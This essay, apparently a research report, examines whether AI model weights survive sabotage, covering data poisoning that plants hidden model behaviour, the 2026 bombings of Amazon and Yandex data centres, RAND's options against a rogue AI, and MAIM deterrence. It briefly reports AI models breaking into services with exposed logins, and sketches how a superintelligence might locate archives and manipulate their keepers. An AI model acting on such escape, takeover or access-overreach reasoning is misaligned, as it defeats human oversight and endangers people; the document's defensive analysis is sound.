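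Attackers can subvert an air-gapped model without breaking in, because training data routinely crosses the air gap. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later allowed users to get around the model's safeguards. Neither attack destroyed a model, but a developer that discovered hidden behaviour in its latest model might have to stop using it and every archived copy made since the bad data went in.

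MIRI argues that a developer can recover from sabotage by going back to the last good version. This works because malware that arrives in June cannot alter a tape that has been on a shelf since May. The protection is nearly complete for a finished model, because its weights no longer change and a copy made on the day training ended stays up to date. The developer can also print the file's fingerprint on paper that day. If a copy later gives the same fingerprint, nobody has altered it since. However, a model that was already corrupt would also match its fingerprint, so the developer has to test the model before archiving it.

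For an unfinished run or a series of new models, the value of old copies depends on how quickly the developer notices the corruption. Suppose it archives a copy every month and tests the latest one, and each test has a 50% chance of revealing the problem. Finding the problem then takes two tests on average, and the chance of missing it for six months is under 2%. If the chance per test is only 10%, which may be closer to the truth for hidden behaviour, the average rises to ten tests and the chance of missing the problem for six months rises to 53%. Detection would probably take even longer if the developer repeated the same test, because a test that misses a hidden behaviour once will probably miss it again.

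A leading developer that had to restore a copy more than ten months old could probably download a better open-weight model instead. If an attack stayed hidden as long as Stuxnet did, the last good copy would be nearly three years old and useful for little besides research. Old copies therefore protect well against damage that shows up in tests, but poorly against subtle changes planted by a patient attacker.

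### Frontier models on isolated government networks

AI companies have also put models on governments' isolated networks. These networks have their own chips, so a copy there, unlike one on tape, could be in use the day after a strike on the company's data centres.

Most of the public examples of AI models on isolated networks are American. Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud for US intelligence agencies with no connection to the internet. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in January 2025 that it would run one of OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and that Venado would then move to a classified network shared with two other nuclear weapons laboratories. Anthropic said in June 2025 that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using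 its Claude Gov models.

These arrangements can change quickly. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Defense Department's classified network. Companies rarely announce which version an agency is running or when it removes one, so a public list of these copies could be wrong within months.

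Outside the United States, Google has offered its Gemini models since August 2025 on air-gapped servers in customers' own buildings. It named three Singaporean government agencies among the organizations interested in the service. A NATO agency ordered air-gapped Google servers that November, though the order does not show that it runs Gemini on them. Governments can also install an open-weight model without outsiders knowing, because even a leading one can fit on a single server.

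Venado indicates how much computing power might survive with such copies. It has 2,560 chips, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor. At 25 chips per copy, it could run about 100 copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. But it has less than a sixth as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3, so it could keep a model running much more easily than it could train a successor.

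It is less clear whether the company could get its weights back. A government that ran the model might hold it only in encrypted form, or under a contract that left the company in control of the keys. If the keys were in the company's data centres, a strike could destroy them and leave the government with a running model that nobody could move or restart. The government's copy may also be older than the company's best model, because each new version needs security approval.

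These networks also share weak points. A classified network can link many sites, so malware that enters at one site may spread to the others. This happened to the US military in 2008, when someone put an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East and the malware spread to classified systems. Several agencies may also take updates from the same supplier. A corrupted update could then reach all their copies, even though those copies would survive a bombing of the supplier's commercial data centres.

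## Data centres bombed in 2026: Amazon in the Gulf and Yandex in Russia

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. This was the first time anyone had bombed the data centres of a major cloud company, one that rents out computing power and storage over the internet. In October, Ukraine attacked three data centres belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and trains its own AI models. The attacks give some idea of how much data and how many chips survive when an enemy hits the buildings that hold them, though neither country was trying to erase an AI developer's archives.

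### Two zones out of three

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, divides its data centres into regions and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply. Zones in the same region are within about 100 km of each other, so software can write the same data to several of them with almost no delay. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, zones back each other up after a local failure such as a fire or a power cut, but customers have to arrange any more distant backup themselves.

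On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's region there. A drone also struck close to a data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire". On 2 March it confirmed the drone strikes in a statement reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The strikes had damaged the structures and cut the power, and water from firefighting had done further damage.

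Amazon had built the region to survive the loss of one zone but not of two at once, according to *Amazon Web Services under fire*. That design is sensible for accidents. If each zone had a 1% chance of burning down in any year, and the fires were independent, at least two would burn down in the same year about once in 3,400 years. But Iran chose both targets, so the losses were not independent, and the war counts as a shared failure in the redundancy formula.

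Spreading copies more widely within the Gulf would not have helped much. Bahrain is several hundred kilometres from the Emirates' main cities, and Iran damaged sites in both countries on the same day. A customer with one copy in the worst-hit Emirati zone and a backup in Bahrain would eventually have lost both.

The third Emirati zone kept running, but some of its services had trouble because they depended on the other two. Amazon began changing its storage software to work with the remaining machines, and prioritised the tools customers needed to copy their data out. A developer with weights in the undamaged zone might therefore have had to wait to reach them. Maersk had a similar problem in 2017, when it lost the index to its surviving backups.

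### The loss of Bahrain

The March strike affected only one zone in Bahrain, and Amazon advised customers to move to its data centres in Europe, the United States or the Asia-Pacific. In early April another strike hit an Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain, a day after Iran had threatened American technology companies in the Middle East, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. A second zone failed that month, and Amazon's whole Bahrain region went offline.

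Reuters reported that most customers had already moved (*Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, The Times of Israel). They had had roughly a month, far longer than an AI developer would need to save its weights. The 2 TB of weights in the earlier example would take 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. But MongoDB, which runs databases on Amazon's machines, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that it could not recover data that customers held only in Bahrain.

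Iran attacked again in July, after its ceasefire with the United States broke down. On 21 July its Revolutionary Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's data infrastructure in Bahrain, but nobody could verify the claim that day (Altawell, 2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). A week later, Bloomberg examined European satellite images that showed damage at two Amazon data centres, in Zallaq and Askar (OODA Loop, *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*). The images are good evidence that the missiles hit, but they are too coarse to show what happened to the disks inside.

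These missiles may have turned a long outage into a permanent loss. At the end of April Amazon expected recovery to take several months, so it presumably still hoped to save something, but by September it had given up on Bahrain. However, it had also given up on one of the Emirati zones, where the reported damage dates from March, so fire and water could have been enough to destroy the data in both countries. Amazon has not said which attack did.

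### What Amazon could not restore

On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore anything customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones. In its original statement on the Emirates, which StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard* reproduces, Amazon added that most customers had resumed operations in other regions "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible".

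The Times of Israel reports that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. Even customers who had spread their data across the Bahraini zones therefore lost it if they had no copy in another region. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* understates the loss by describing it as data held at two facilities.

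The drones may not have destroyed all the data in the zones they disabled. In September, Amazon was still trying to recover the second Emirati zone that had gone down on 1 March. A strike can put a copy out of use for six months or more without anyone knowing whether the data survived.

Copies outside Amazon's cloud helped too. EnterpriseAM, a business news site that went offline in March, moved to another Amazon region and restored its missing data by hand from its own local systems. That took a day or two, though a news site has far less data than an AI developer.

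Some governments want important data to stay within their borders, which in a country as small as Bahrain can leave every copy within range of the same missiles. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that the attacks weaken the case for requiring this, but that moving data abroad may help less if an enemy is targeting the American companies that store it. An AI developer forbidden to send weights overseas would also have to keep every copy at home, though in a country the size of the United States it could still put its vaults thousands of kilometres apart.

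Amazon has not published how much data it lost, according to Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku*. There are no reports that an AI developer lost weights or training data, but a developer would have little reason to announce such a loss.

An outage was enough to serve Iran's aims, so it didn't need to find every copy of the data. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, disrupt daily life and warn anyone who supported the US military. RUSI thinks Iran probably didn't know whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings it hit. In July Iran described its attack as retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*.

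### Three Yandex sites in four days

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's five large data centres in Russia between 8 and 11 October. Two of these, in Sasovo and Vladimir, housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which it used mainly to train AI models. The details below come from Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026), Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026) and Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*.

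| Site | Date | Reported damage | Supercomputers and their Nvidia A100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | 8 October | Fire; whole site shut down | Chervonenkis (1,592) and Lyapunov (1,096) |
| Kaluga | 9 October | Part of the site disabled | None reported |
| Vladimir | 11 October | Five of nine structures hit; whole site shut down | Galushkin (1,088) |

Yandex's taxi, food delivery, email and payment services failed. Services run by other companies that relied on its cloud also failed, including those of Russian Railways and several news agencies. After the Sasovo zone of its cloud stopped, Yandex had to limit how much computing power customers could add in the other zones. The surviving sites had to take over the work of the lost ones.

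A source familiar with Yandex's systems told the news site The Bell that the company could cope with losing one site, but that losing three might endanger its core services, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Yandex recovered faster than this warning suggests. Some main services were back by 12 October, and the basic functions of its advertising system returned on 20 October. On 23 October engineers restored access to 90.47% of cloud customers' data, partly by moving it to a new site that opened the same day. Around 26 October, some users of Yandex Disk, the company's file storage service, still could not reach all their files, according to 360.ru's *«Яндекс» вывез три суперкомпьютера в новые места*.

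Yandex has not said how much of this data came from copies at other sites and how much from disks that survived the fires. It is also unclear whether the remaining 9.5% was lost or only slow to restore. Recovering 90% of its data could still leave an AI developer without a working model, because a large model's weights usually fill dozens of separate files and the model cannot run properly if one is missing. If a model had 50 files and each had an independent 90% chance of surviving, the chance of keeping all of them would be about 0.5%. In practice, the files would probably be stored together and either all survive or all burn. With one complete copy elsewhere, the developer could restore the model either way.

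### Did the supercomputers survive?

Early reports suggested that Ukraine had destroyed most of Russia's capacity to train large models. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* said the machines at Sasovo had probably not survived, given the size of the fire. The Russian outlet T-Invariant reported that soot had entered the server racks through a cooling system that draws in outside air, causing widespread short circuits. It expected cleaning to take up to half a year and replacing the damaged chips years, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026).

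On 26 October, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites (UA.News, *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*). It said it would keep using them to train language models but gave no date for restarting them (CNews, *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях*, 2026).

Yandex has a commercial reason to play down its losses, and no outsider has publicly confirmed its account. But it knows the state of its own machines, while the earlier reports relied on inference and unnamed sources. More than 500 of its staff had used the supercomputers, so a false statement would be hard to keep up. Most of the chips probably survived, but Yandex could not use them for more than two weeks.

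The move was possible partly because the machines are small by current standards. Together they have 3,776 chips, or 472 servers at eight chips each, which a modest convoy of lorries could carry. They need about 3 megawatts of power, which many existing buildings can supply. Meta's Llama 3 cluster, which used the next generation of chips, had about 13 times as much computing power. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips needs well over 100 megawatts and elaborate cooling. If drones wrecked its building but spared the chips, the developer might not find another site that could power and cool them.

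Moving the supercomputers also made them harder to attack again. Yandex had publicly named the towns they were in in 2021, and Vedomosti's *Россия поднялась на девятую строчку в мировом рейтинге суперкомпьютеров* (2021) printed the list. Yandex has not announced the new addresses, so an attacker would first have to find them. But a supercomputer is much harder to hide than a backup tape, because it draws power, gives off heat and needs a staff.

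### Yandex's models and data

Yandex has not said where it kept its model weights and training data, or whether it lost any. The supercomputers had trained YandexGPT, its main language model. Current models probably also existed on the servers that answered users' requests, and Yandex had many more of those servers at other sites. Nobody outside the company knows how many sites held such copies or whether any were offline. Unfinished training runs and raw training data would have been at greater risk.

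The strikes could slow Yandex's training even if it lost no files or supercomputers. CNews reports that a Yandex executive told Forbes in September that the company automatically switches some servers from answering requests by day to training at night. With three sites damaged, the remaining servers had more requests to answer and less time for training. An attacker can therefore slow the training of a new model by hitting ordinary servers.

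### Why the chips would be harder to replace than the files

If the fires had destroyed the A100s, Yandex could not legally have bought more. The Centrum.cz article on the Galushkin machine explains that the United States restricts sales to Russia of the A100, its successor the H100 and systems built from them. Money was a smaller obstacle, since a Russian specialist estimated in 2021 that Chervonenkis, the largest of the three, might have cost only $7–10 million. Yandex could have tried to buy chips through intermediaries at a much higher price, or switched to Chinese ones, as Tom's Hardware expected. Switching would have meant adapting its software, and chips were in short supply worldwide.

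Lost weights would have been easier to replace, at least with something similar. Yandex could have downloaded the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro from a Chinese website in about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and three of its 472 servers together have enough memory to hold it. The model would probably also have been more capable than anything Yandex had trained itself. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, a much wider gap than the one between open and closed models.

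Losing its files would still have set Yandex back, because its models are tuned for Russian and for its products, and the conversations and search records it trained them on cannot be downloaded. But if it had chips, it could have adapted an open model and collected new records as people used it, whereas it could have done very little if it had the files but no chips. A leading American developer's situation would differ, because its models are more capable than the open ones and it can buy chips legally, though it might wait many months for a large order.

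### Sberbank and the data centres in Ukraine

In mid-October Ukrainian drones also attacked a data centre in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and another of the country's main AI developers. The bank said its operations were unaffected, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. The Council on Foreign Relations says the site is still under construction. If so, it probably held no archives, and the attack could only have delayed the computing power Sberbank planned to add.

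Ukraine's strikes followed Russian attacks that had damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies since 23 September, Tom's Hardware reports. On that day Russia destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the web host MiroHost. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). MiroHost had expected an attack and prepared for it, while many of Amazon's customers began moving only after the first drones had hit. An AI developer could protect its weights the way MiroHost protected its websites, but reserving a second large cluster abroad would be far more expensive.

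Ukraine's intentions are less clear than Russia's losses. Politico reported that the Yandex strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, according to UA.News. The Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of a former machine-tool factory, and the drones there may have been aimed at industrial buildings. In the same report, the legal scholar Kubo Mačák says that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it gives a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs military AI tools could meet that test. If a developer supplies its model to an army, the army also holds a copy of the weights, but the developer's own data centres may become more likely targets.

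### Survival in the Gulf and in Russia

In the Gulf, whether customers kept their data depended mainly on where they had stored copies. Those with a copy in another region lost some time, while those with data only in Bahrain lost it permanently. Amazon could replace the servers, and its customers could rent others within days. In Russia, most of the customers' data was available again within about two weeks. Export controls made the chips there harder to replace than the data, so if they had burned, Yandex might have been short of computing power for years. It avoided that loss, if its statement of 26 October is right.

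Both campaigns gave the owners time to react. Iran disabled a second zone in Bahrain about a month after damaging the first, and Ukraine took four days to hit three sites. A state that wanted to destroy a developer's weights would try to hit every known site at once, perhaps after hackers had erased the copies they could reach. Survival rates in such an attack would therefore probably be lower than in 2026, at least for copies in data centres whose addresses are public.

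Such an attacker would also have to strike targets much further away. Iran never tried to destroy the data that Amazon's customers had moved out of the Gulf. Doing so would have meant bombing or hacking data centres in Europe, Asia and the United States, and finding whatever the customers had kept in their own offices.

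## Trying to reach every copy at once: RAND's study of global options

Iran and Ukraine each attacked a few buildings whose locations they already knew. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, asked how the United States might attack a "rogue AI" rather than a rival's archive. He meant a system acting outside human control that had spread, or was about to spread, to computers worldwide and threatened a catastrophe.

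A rogue AI of this kind needs chips and power to run, but weights stored on a tape need neither, so an attack could stop every running copy and leave every stored one intact. Whether the copies are running or stored, the attacker has to destroy all of them, because one survivor is enough to start again. If each copy could make one more every day, a single survivor would become more than 1,000 copies in ten days.

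Vermeer chose three options that might reach the whole world and that the United States could attempt quickly without its allies. He left out cutting the power to data centres, which is a local measure, and bombing them, which he thought would be hard to do on a global scale. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he said that people propose "wild options" without considering how well they would work.

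### Nuclear explosions in space

The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The radiation from each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse in the air below, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin small components. Longer wires pick up more, and a slower part of the pulse can damage the power grid.

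One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field is close to its peak over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimated that the United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of its mainland, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. It would also have to space them out, because the air needs time to recover after each one. Nobody knows how long that takes, but the delay might give owners in places not yet hit time to unplug their equipment.

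A tenth of the world's land could include most large data centres, which need plenty of power and fast connections, but a backup tape could be anywhere. Covering all the land would take about 1,500 explosions, by Vermeer's arithmetic.

Vermeer thought the option would make sense only if four conditions held. The pulse would have to do enough damage to electronics, the United States would need enough suitable weapons, the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people, and other nuclear powers would have to refrain from firing back. He doubted that all four could hold at once and concluded that the pulse may not be viable. He warned that if the AI could recover "from backed-up systems", people would have crippled their own power and communications just when they needed them to fight it.

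An attacker that didn't care about people could ignore some of these objections. But it would still have to destroy the stored copies, and a pulse is poorly suited to that.

### What a pulse would do to a stored copy

Switched-off equipment is safer than running equipment but not immune. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)*, explain that in some failures the pulse only triggers the damage, and power from the equipment's own supply causes most of it. They also say a wristwatch is too small for the pulse to affect. An unplugged server is somewhere between running equipment and a wristwatch in vulnerability, because it has no long cables attached but still contains plenty of wiring. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon above a modern city's electronics, so Savage and colleagues reject predictions that everything would fail and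 predictions that little would happen.

Magnetic tape is much easier to assess because it has no circuits. An attacker needs a strong magnetic field to erase it. In a radio wave far from its source, the electric field divided by the magnetic field is always about 377 ohms, so a pulse of 50,000 volts per metre has a magnetic field of about 133 amperes per metre. *Erasing Myths About Magnetic Media* (Geller, 1976) reported the other figures in this table, which come from tests at the US National Bureau of Standards.

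| Magnetic field | Amperes per metre | Effect on tape of the 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulse at its peak | About 133 | None expected |
| Strongest airport metal detector tested | 398 | No data lost |
| Alternating field around a cassette | 8,000 | Signal about 18% weaker, still readable |
| Field needed to erase a tape completely | More than 20,000–23,000 | All data lost |
| Large horseshoe magnet | About 80,000 | Some data lost when touching the reel, none from an inch away |

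The pulse would therefore be about 150 times too weak to erase such a tape. Even if reflection from the ground doubled its strength, it would be weaker than the metal detector's field. Modern data tape is even harder to erase because manufacturers use more strongly magnetic particles. Geller also mentioned reports that recorded data had survived the pulse from a nuclear explosion, but gave no details, so the calculation is better evidence.

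Heat is a greater danger. Two reels in Geller's tests still worked after exposure to 99°C but would not load after 110°C, and a fire in the vault would be much hotter. The reels ran again two months later, but they shed their coating.

Optical discs have no circuits either, and they would almost certainly survive the pulse, although this is an inference from physics, not a test result. Strong microwaves can burn the thin reflective layer of metal that usually lies beside the tiny marks storing a disc's data, but the pulse is too brief to deliver much energy. At full strength for a few tens of nanoseconds, it would deliver about a tenth of a joule per square metre, or about a thousandth of a joule to a 12-centimetre disc, which a kitchen microwave oven puts out in about a millionth of a second.

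A surviving tape is useless without a drive to read it, and a pulse could damage the drive's electronics. In 2024 a single company, Western Digital, made the recording heads for the entire tape industry. The National Academies' *Current Data Storage Technologies* (2024) estimates that setting up another supplier could take three to five years. If a pulse wrecked both the drives and the factory that makes their heads, a developer might be unable to read its intact tapes for years.

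Spare equipment is simple to protect from an electromagnetic pulse. *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines* (2019), an official American guide from the National Coordinating Center for Communications, recommends unplugging it and wrapping it in aluminium foil or putting it in a metal container that blocks the pulse. A developer could protect a spare tape drive this way for little more than the cost of the drive. It could store a few servers the same way, and 25 spare GPUs would be enough to run the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

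A shielded room can protect equipment that has to stay on. According to Vermeer, even an ordinary windowless, metal-clad building reduces the field tenfold. The American guidelines recommend a reduction of at least 30 decibels for systems that can be down for only minutes, which would cut a field of 50,000 volts per metre to about 1,600. For systems that can be down for only seconds, they recommend 80 decibels, which would cut it to about 5. Meeting the stricter standard adds an estimated 1–5% to the cost of a new system if the owner plans for it from the start. The draft SL5 standard already includes shielded walls around model weights. These walls would also weaken an incoming pulse if the cables entering the room had filters.

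### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer's next option was to cut the rogue AI's copies off from one another so they could not spread or coordinate. He considered disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting internet exchanges and undersea cables.

Disrupting the routing system would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States. The directory is an easier target, because nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are based in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. After about a day without those servers, most attempts to look up a name would fail. But a capable AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses and connect without the directory.

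The internet has more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 undersea cables, counting those still planned. Disabling a few of the busiest would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some. Vermeer thought it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything fast enough. The attempt would also damage banking, industrial control systems, emergency services and the armed forces, and people would have to hunt down the AI without the internet.

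Even a complete internet shutdown would not delete any copies. Vermeer said it could contain the AI but not eradicate it. A developer could still drive a tape to a cluster and load it, since neither step needs the internet. Online copies would also be safer, because an attacker working through the network would have cut off its own access. The shutdown would mainly hurt anyone who had planned to download an open-weight model but had not yet done so.

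### Programs sent against the AI

Vermeer's last option was to use other software against the rogue AI. One design, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. The vermin would have to modify themselves to survive in new surroundings. Ideally they would have a built-in off switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it.

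The other design, a "hunter/killer AI", would break into the machines the rogue AI had occupied and delete it. Its owners might have to loosen their control for it to win, and it might then escape their control altogether. But they could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power a little at a time. That advantage would be smaller against a rival developer, which has its own data centres and staff to defend them.

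Vermeer judged these programs more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, and less destructive, but highly speculative. He did not estimate how many machines they could reach. The programs could not reach a disconnected tape, but they could make it harder to use. Vermin without an off switch might still be slowing computers years later, and a hunter might delete the model as soon as someone loaded it onto a connected machine. The tape's owner would need clean machines that stayed off the network.

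Vermeer also suggested using the options in layers, with the hunter first, then a shutdown, and the pulse as a last resort. If 10,000 copies were running, the hunter deleted 90% of them and the pulse disabled 90% of the rest, 100 copies would remain. Layers work well against copies that each layer can reach, but a tape that none of them can harm would survive all three. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan joint responses in advance, and that preventing such a crisis mattered most.

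### Could a far more capable AI find the tapes?

Vermeer considered what the United States could do with tools that exist or that it might plausibly build. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might do better. The best argument for this, which doesn't depend on a new weapon, is that the AI could find the tapes. Somebody stored each one, and the AI could work out where from what that person wrote, bought or told others.

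There is good evidence that this would work for archives in a company's catalogue. Google could recall 5,000 tapes from storage in 2012 only because it knew which ones it needed, and an intruder who read the same records would have known too. AI systems can already get into places that might hold such records. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face used exposed logins to enter at least four public services, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

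A copy left out of the catalogue might still leave traces, such as an order for cartridges, a log showing that 2 TB was read or a courier's invoice. The AI could also estimate how many copies it had missed, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a search of purchase records turns up 40 copies, a separate search of staff messages turns up 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second search found 24 of the 40 copies on the first list, or 60%. If its 30 copies are also 60% of all copies, there are 50 in total. Together the searches found 46, so they missed about four.

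That estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent. Someone who hides a tape carefully will keep it out of both the purchase records and the staff messages, so neither search would find it and the estimate would not count it.

Once the AI knew where a tape was, it might persuade or pay somebody to destroy it, or trick them into doing so. People are a weakness of offline archives. *A risk assessment of the Piql Preservation Services* (Agerup, Nystuen and colleagues, 2016) studied a Norwegian system that stores data on photographic film designed to last 500 years. It rated electromagnetic pulses among the less severe threats and theft or sabotage by insiders among the severe ones. One archive of this film is in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in the Arctic (Skogan, Bøifot and colleagues, 2022, *Characterization of the chemical, biological and radiological environment*). The mine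 would protect the film from most bombs, but not from an employee with access to it.

But an AI might not be able to win over every keeper at about the same time. Stuxnet's creators needed three years to get one person into one plant. An AI could approach thousands of people at once, but each approach might give it away. If it approached 20 keepers and each had a 10% chance of reporting it, there would be an 88% chance that at least one reported it. A forged order to destroy old tapes might attract less suspicion, unless the vault's staff had to confirm such orders face to face.

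The AI could also act through machines. The attacks in the Gulf and Russia are good evidence that drones can wreck a building at a known address, but states built and launched those drones. Vermeer's scenario assumes that a sufficiently dangerous AI might control physical systems and survive without human maintainers, but he did not try to show that this would happen. An AI might gain such control by taking over an army's drones or a robot factory, though either would be hard to do unnoticed.

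The chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose the AI has a 95% chance each of finding a given tape, getting a person or machine to it, and destroying it before anyone moves it. It then has an 86% chance of destroying that tape, but only a 21% chance of destroying all of ten such tapes. If every step is 99% likely to succeed, the chance of destroying all ten rises to 74%. These figures treat the steps as independent. An AI that had taken control of a whole country might do much better, because it could search every building there.

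Researchers disagree about how well people could defend themselves against a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a RAND paper as optimistic that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure. A hidden tape is easier to defend than a power grid because it doesn't have to keep running. Greater intelligence would also help little in finding the tape if there were no evidence of where it was.

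However, the attacker might not need to find that tape. The owner can't use the archived model without loading it onto chips, and a cluster is much harder to hide than a tape. An AI that could watch every cluster in the world could wait for the model to appear on one and destroy it then. This would require lasting control over the world's chips, much as Yudkowsky's fuller version of "burn all GPUs" did.

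## Sabotage as deterrence: what destroying clusters buys if archives remain

A state that only wants to slow a rival, or frighten it into stopping, might succeed by destroying the rival's clusters and leaving its archives alone. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten such sabotage to deter one another from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They called the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

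### What MAIM proposes

The argument is that a state that alone had superintelligence might design weapons its rivals could not resist, and perhaps even find a way around their nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If the state expected sabotage, it would have less reason to race and might agree to limits that both sides could check. The proposal is partly a prediction that states will behave this way and partly advice on how to make the result stable.

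The sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with espionage to learn how far a rival has got. Next come covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres, and physical strikes on data centres or their power supply. The last step is a wider conflict that threatens targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival several chances to back down. Hendrycks suggested that sabotage would be justified against, for example, a project in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no people involved. He expected such a project to take months to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

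In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) list the weak points that make deterrence by sabotage possible. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to move underground easily. Security at most developers is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A backup tape in a vault has few of these weaknesses, which mostly affect working projects. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Keeping an offline copy of the weights is mild by comparison, because the owner cannot run it without chips.

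### Denial or delay

In deterrence theory, a threat of denial persuades a rival that it will fail, while a threat of punishment persuades it that the harm it would suffer outweighs the benefits of success. David Abecassis argued in MIRI's essay on MAIM that the proposal relies on denial but that sabotage is too weak to deliver it. After an attack, the developer can go back to its last good checkpoint, so it loses only the work done since then and the time needed for repairs.

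Offline archives can reduce the effect of repeated sabotage from a complete halt to a moderate slowdown. Suppose a training run needs six months of work, the developer stores an offline checkpoint every month, and an attacker ruins the run every three months. At each attack, the newest checkpoint is two weeks old on average, and we can assume that cleaning the machines takes another two weeks. The developer loses four weeks in every thirteen, so it finishes in just under nine months. Without checkpoints, it would start again from nothing every three months and never finish.

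Abecassis had seen a similar pattern in tabletop exercises, in which players act out an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress at a reduced pace. Espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes did not halt AI development in any exercise that Abecassis had seen. The sample is small, and the results depend on what the organizers assume about sabotage, so this is weak evidence.

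Abecassis also doubted that the threat of delay would change a state's mind. If a government believed it would either dominate the world or be at a rival's mercy, it might accept many delays and keep going. The rival would then have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

Wildeford and Delaney reached a similar conclusion in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A state can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere, spread it over several sites or put it underground. They also pointed out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. Sabotage might also provoke a response far worse than losing the race. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

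They added that China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and so keep up without destroying anything. A reply posted below their article, apparently by one of MAIM's authors, accepted this and suggested that theft is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. But theft also creates another copy, so if the two states later agreed that the model was too dangerous to exist, each would have to trust the other to delete it.

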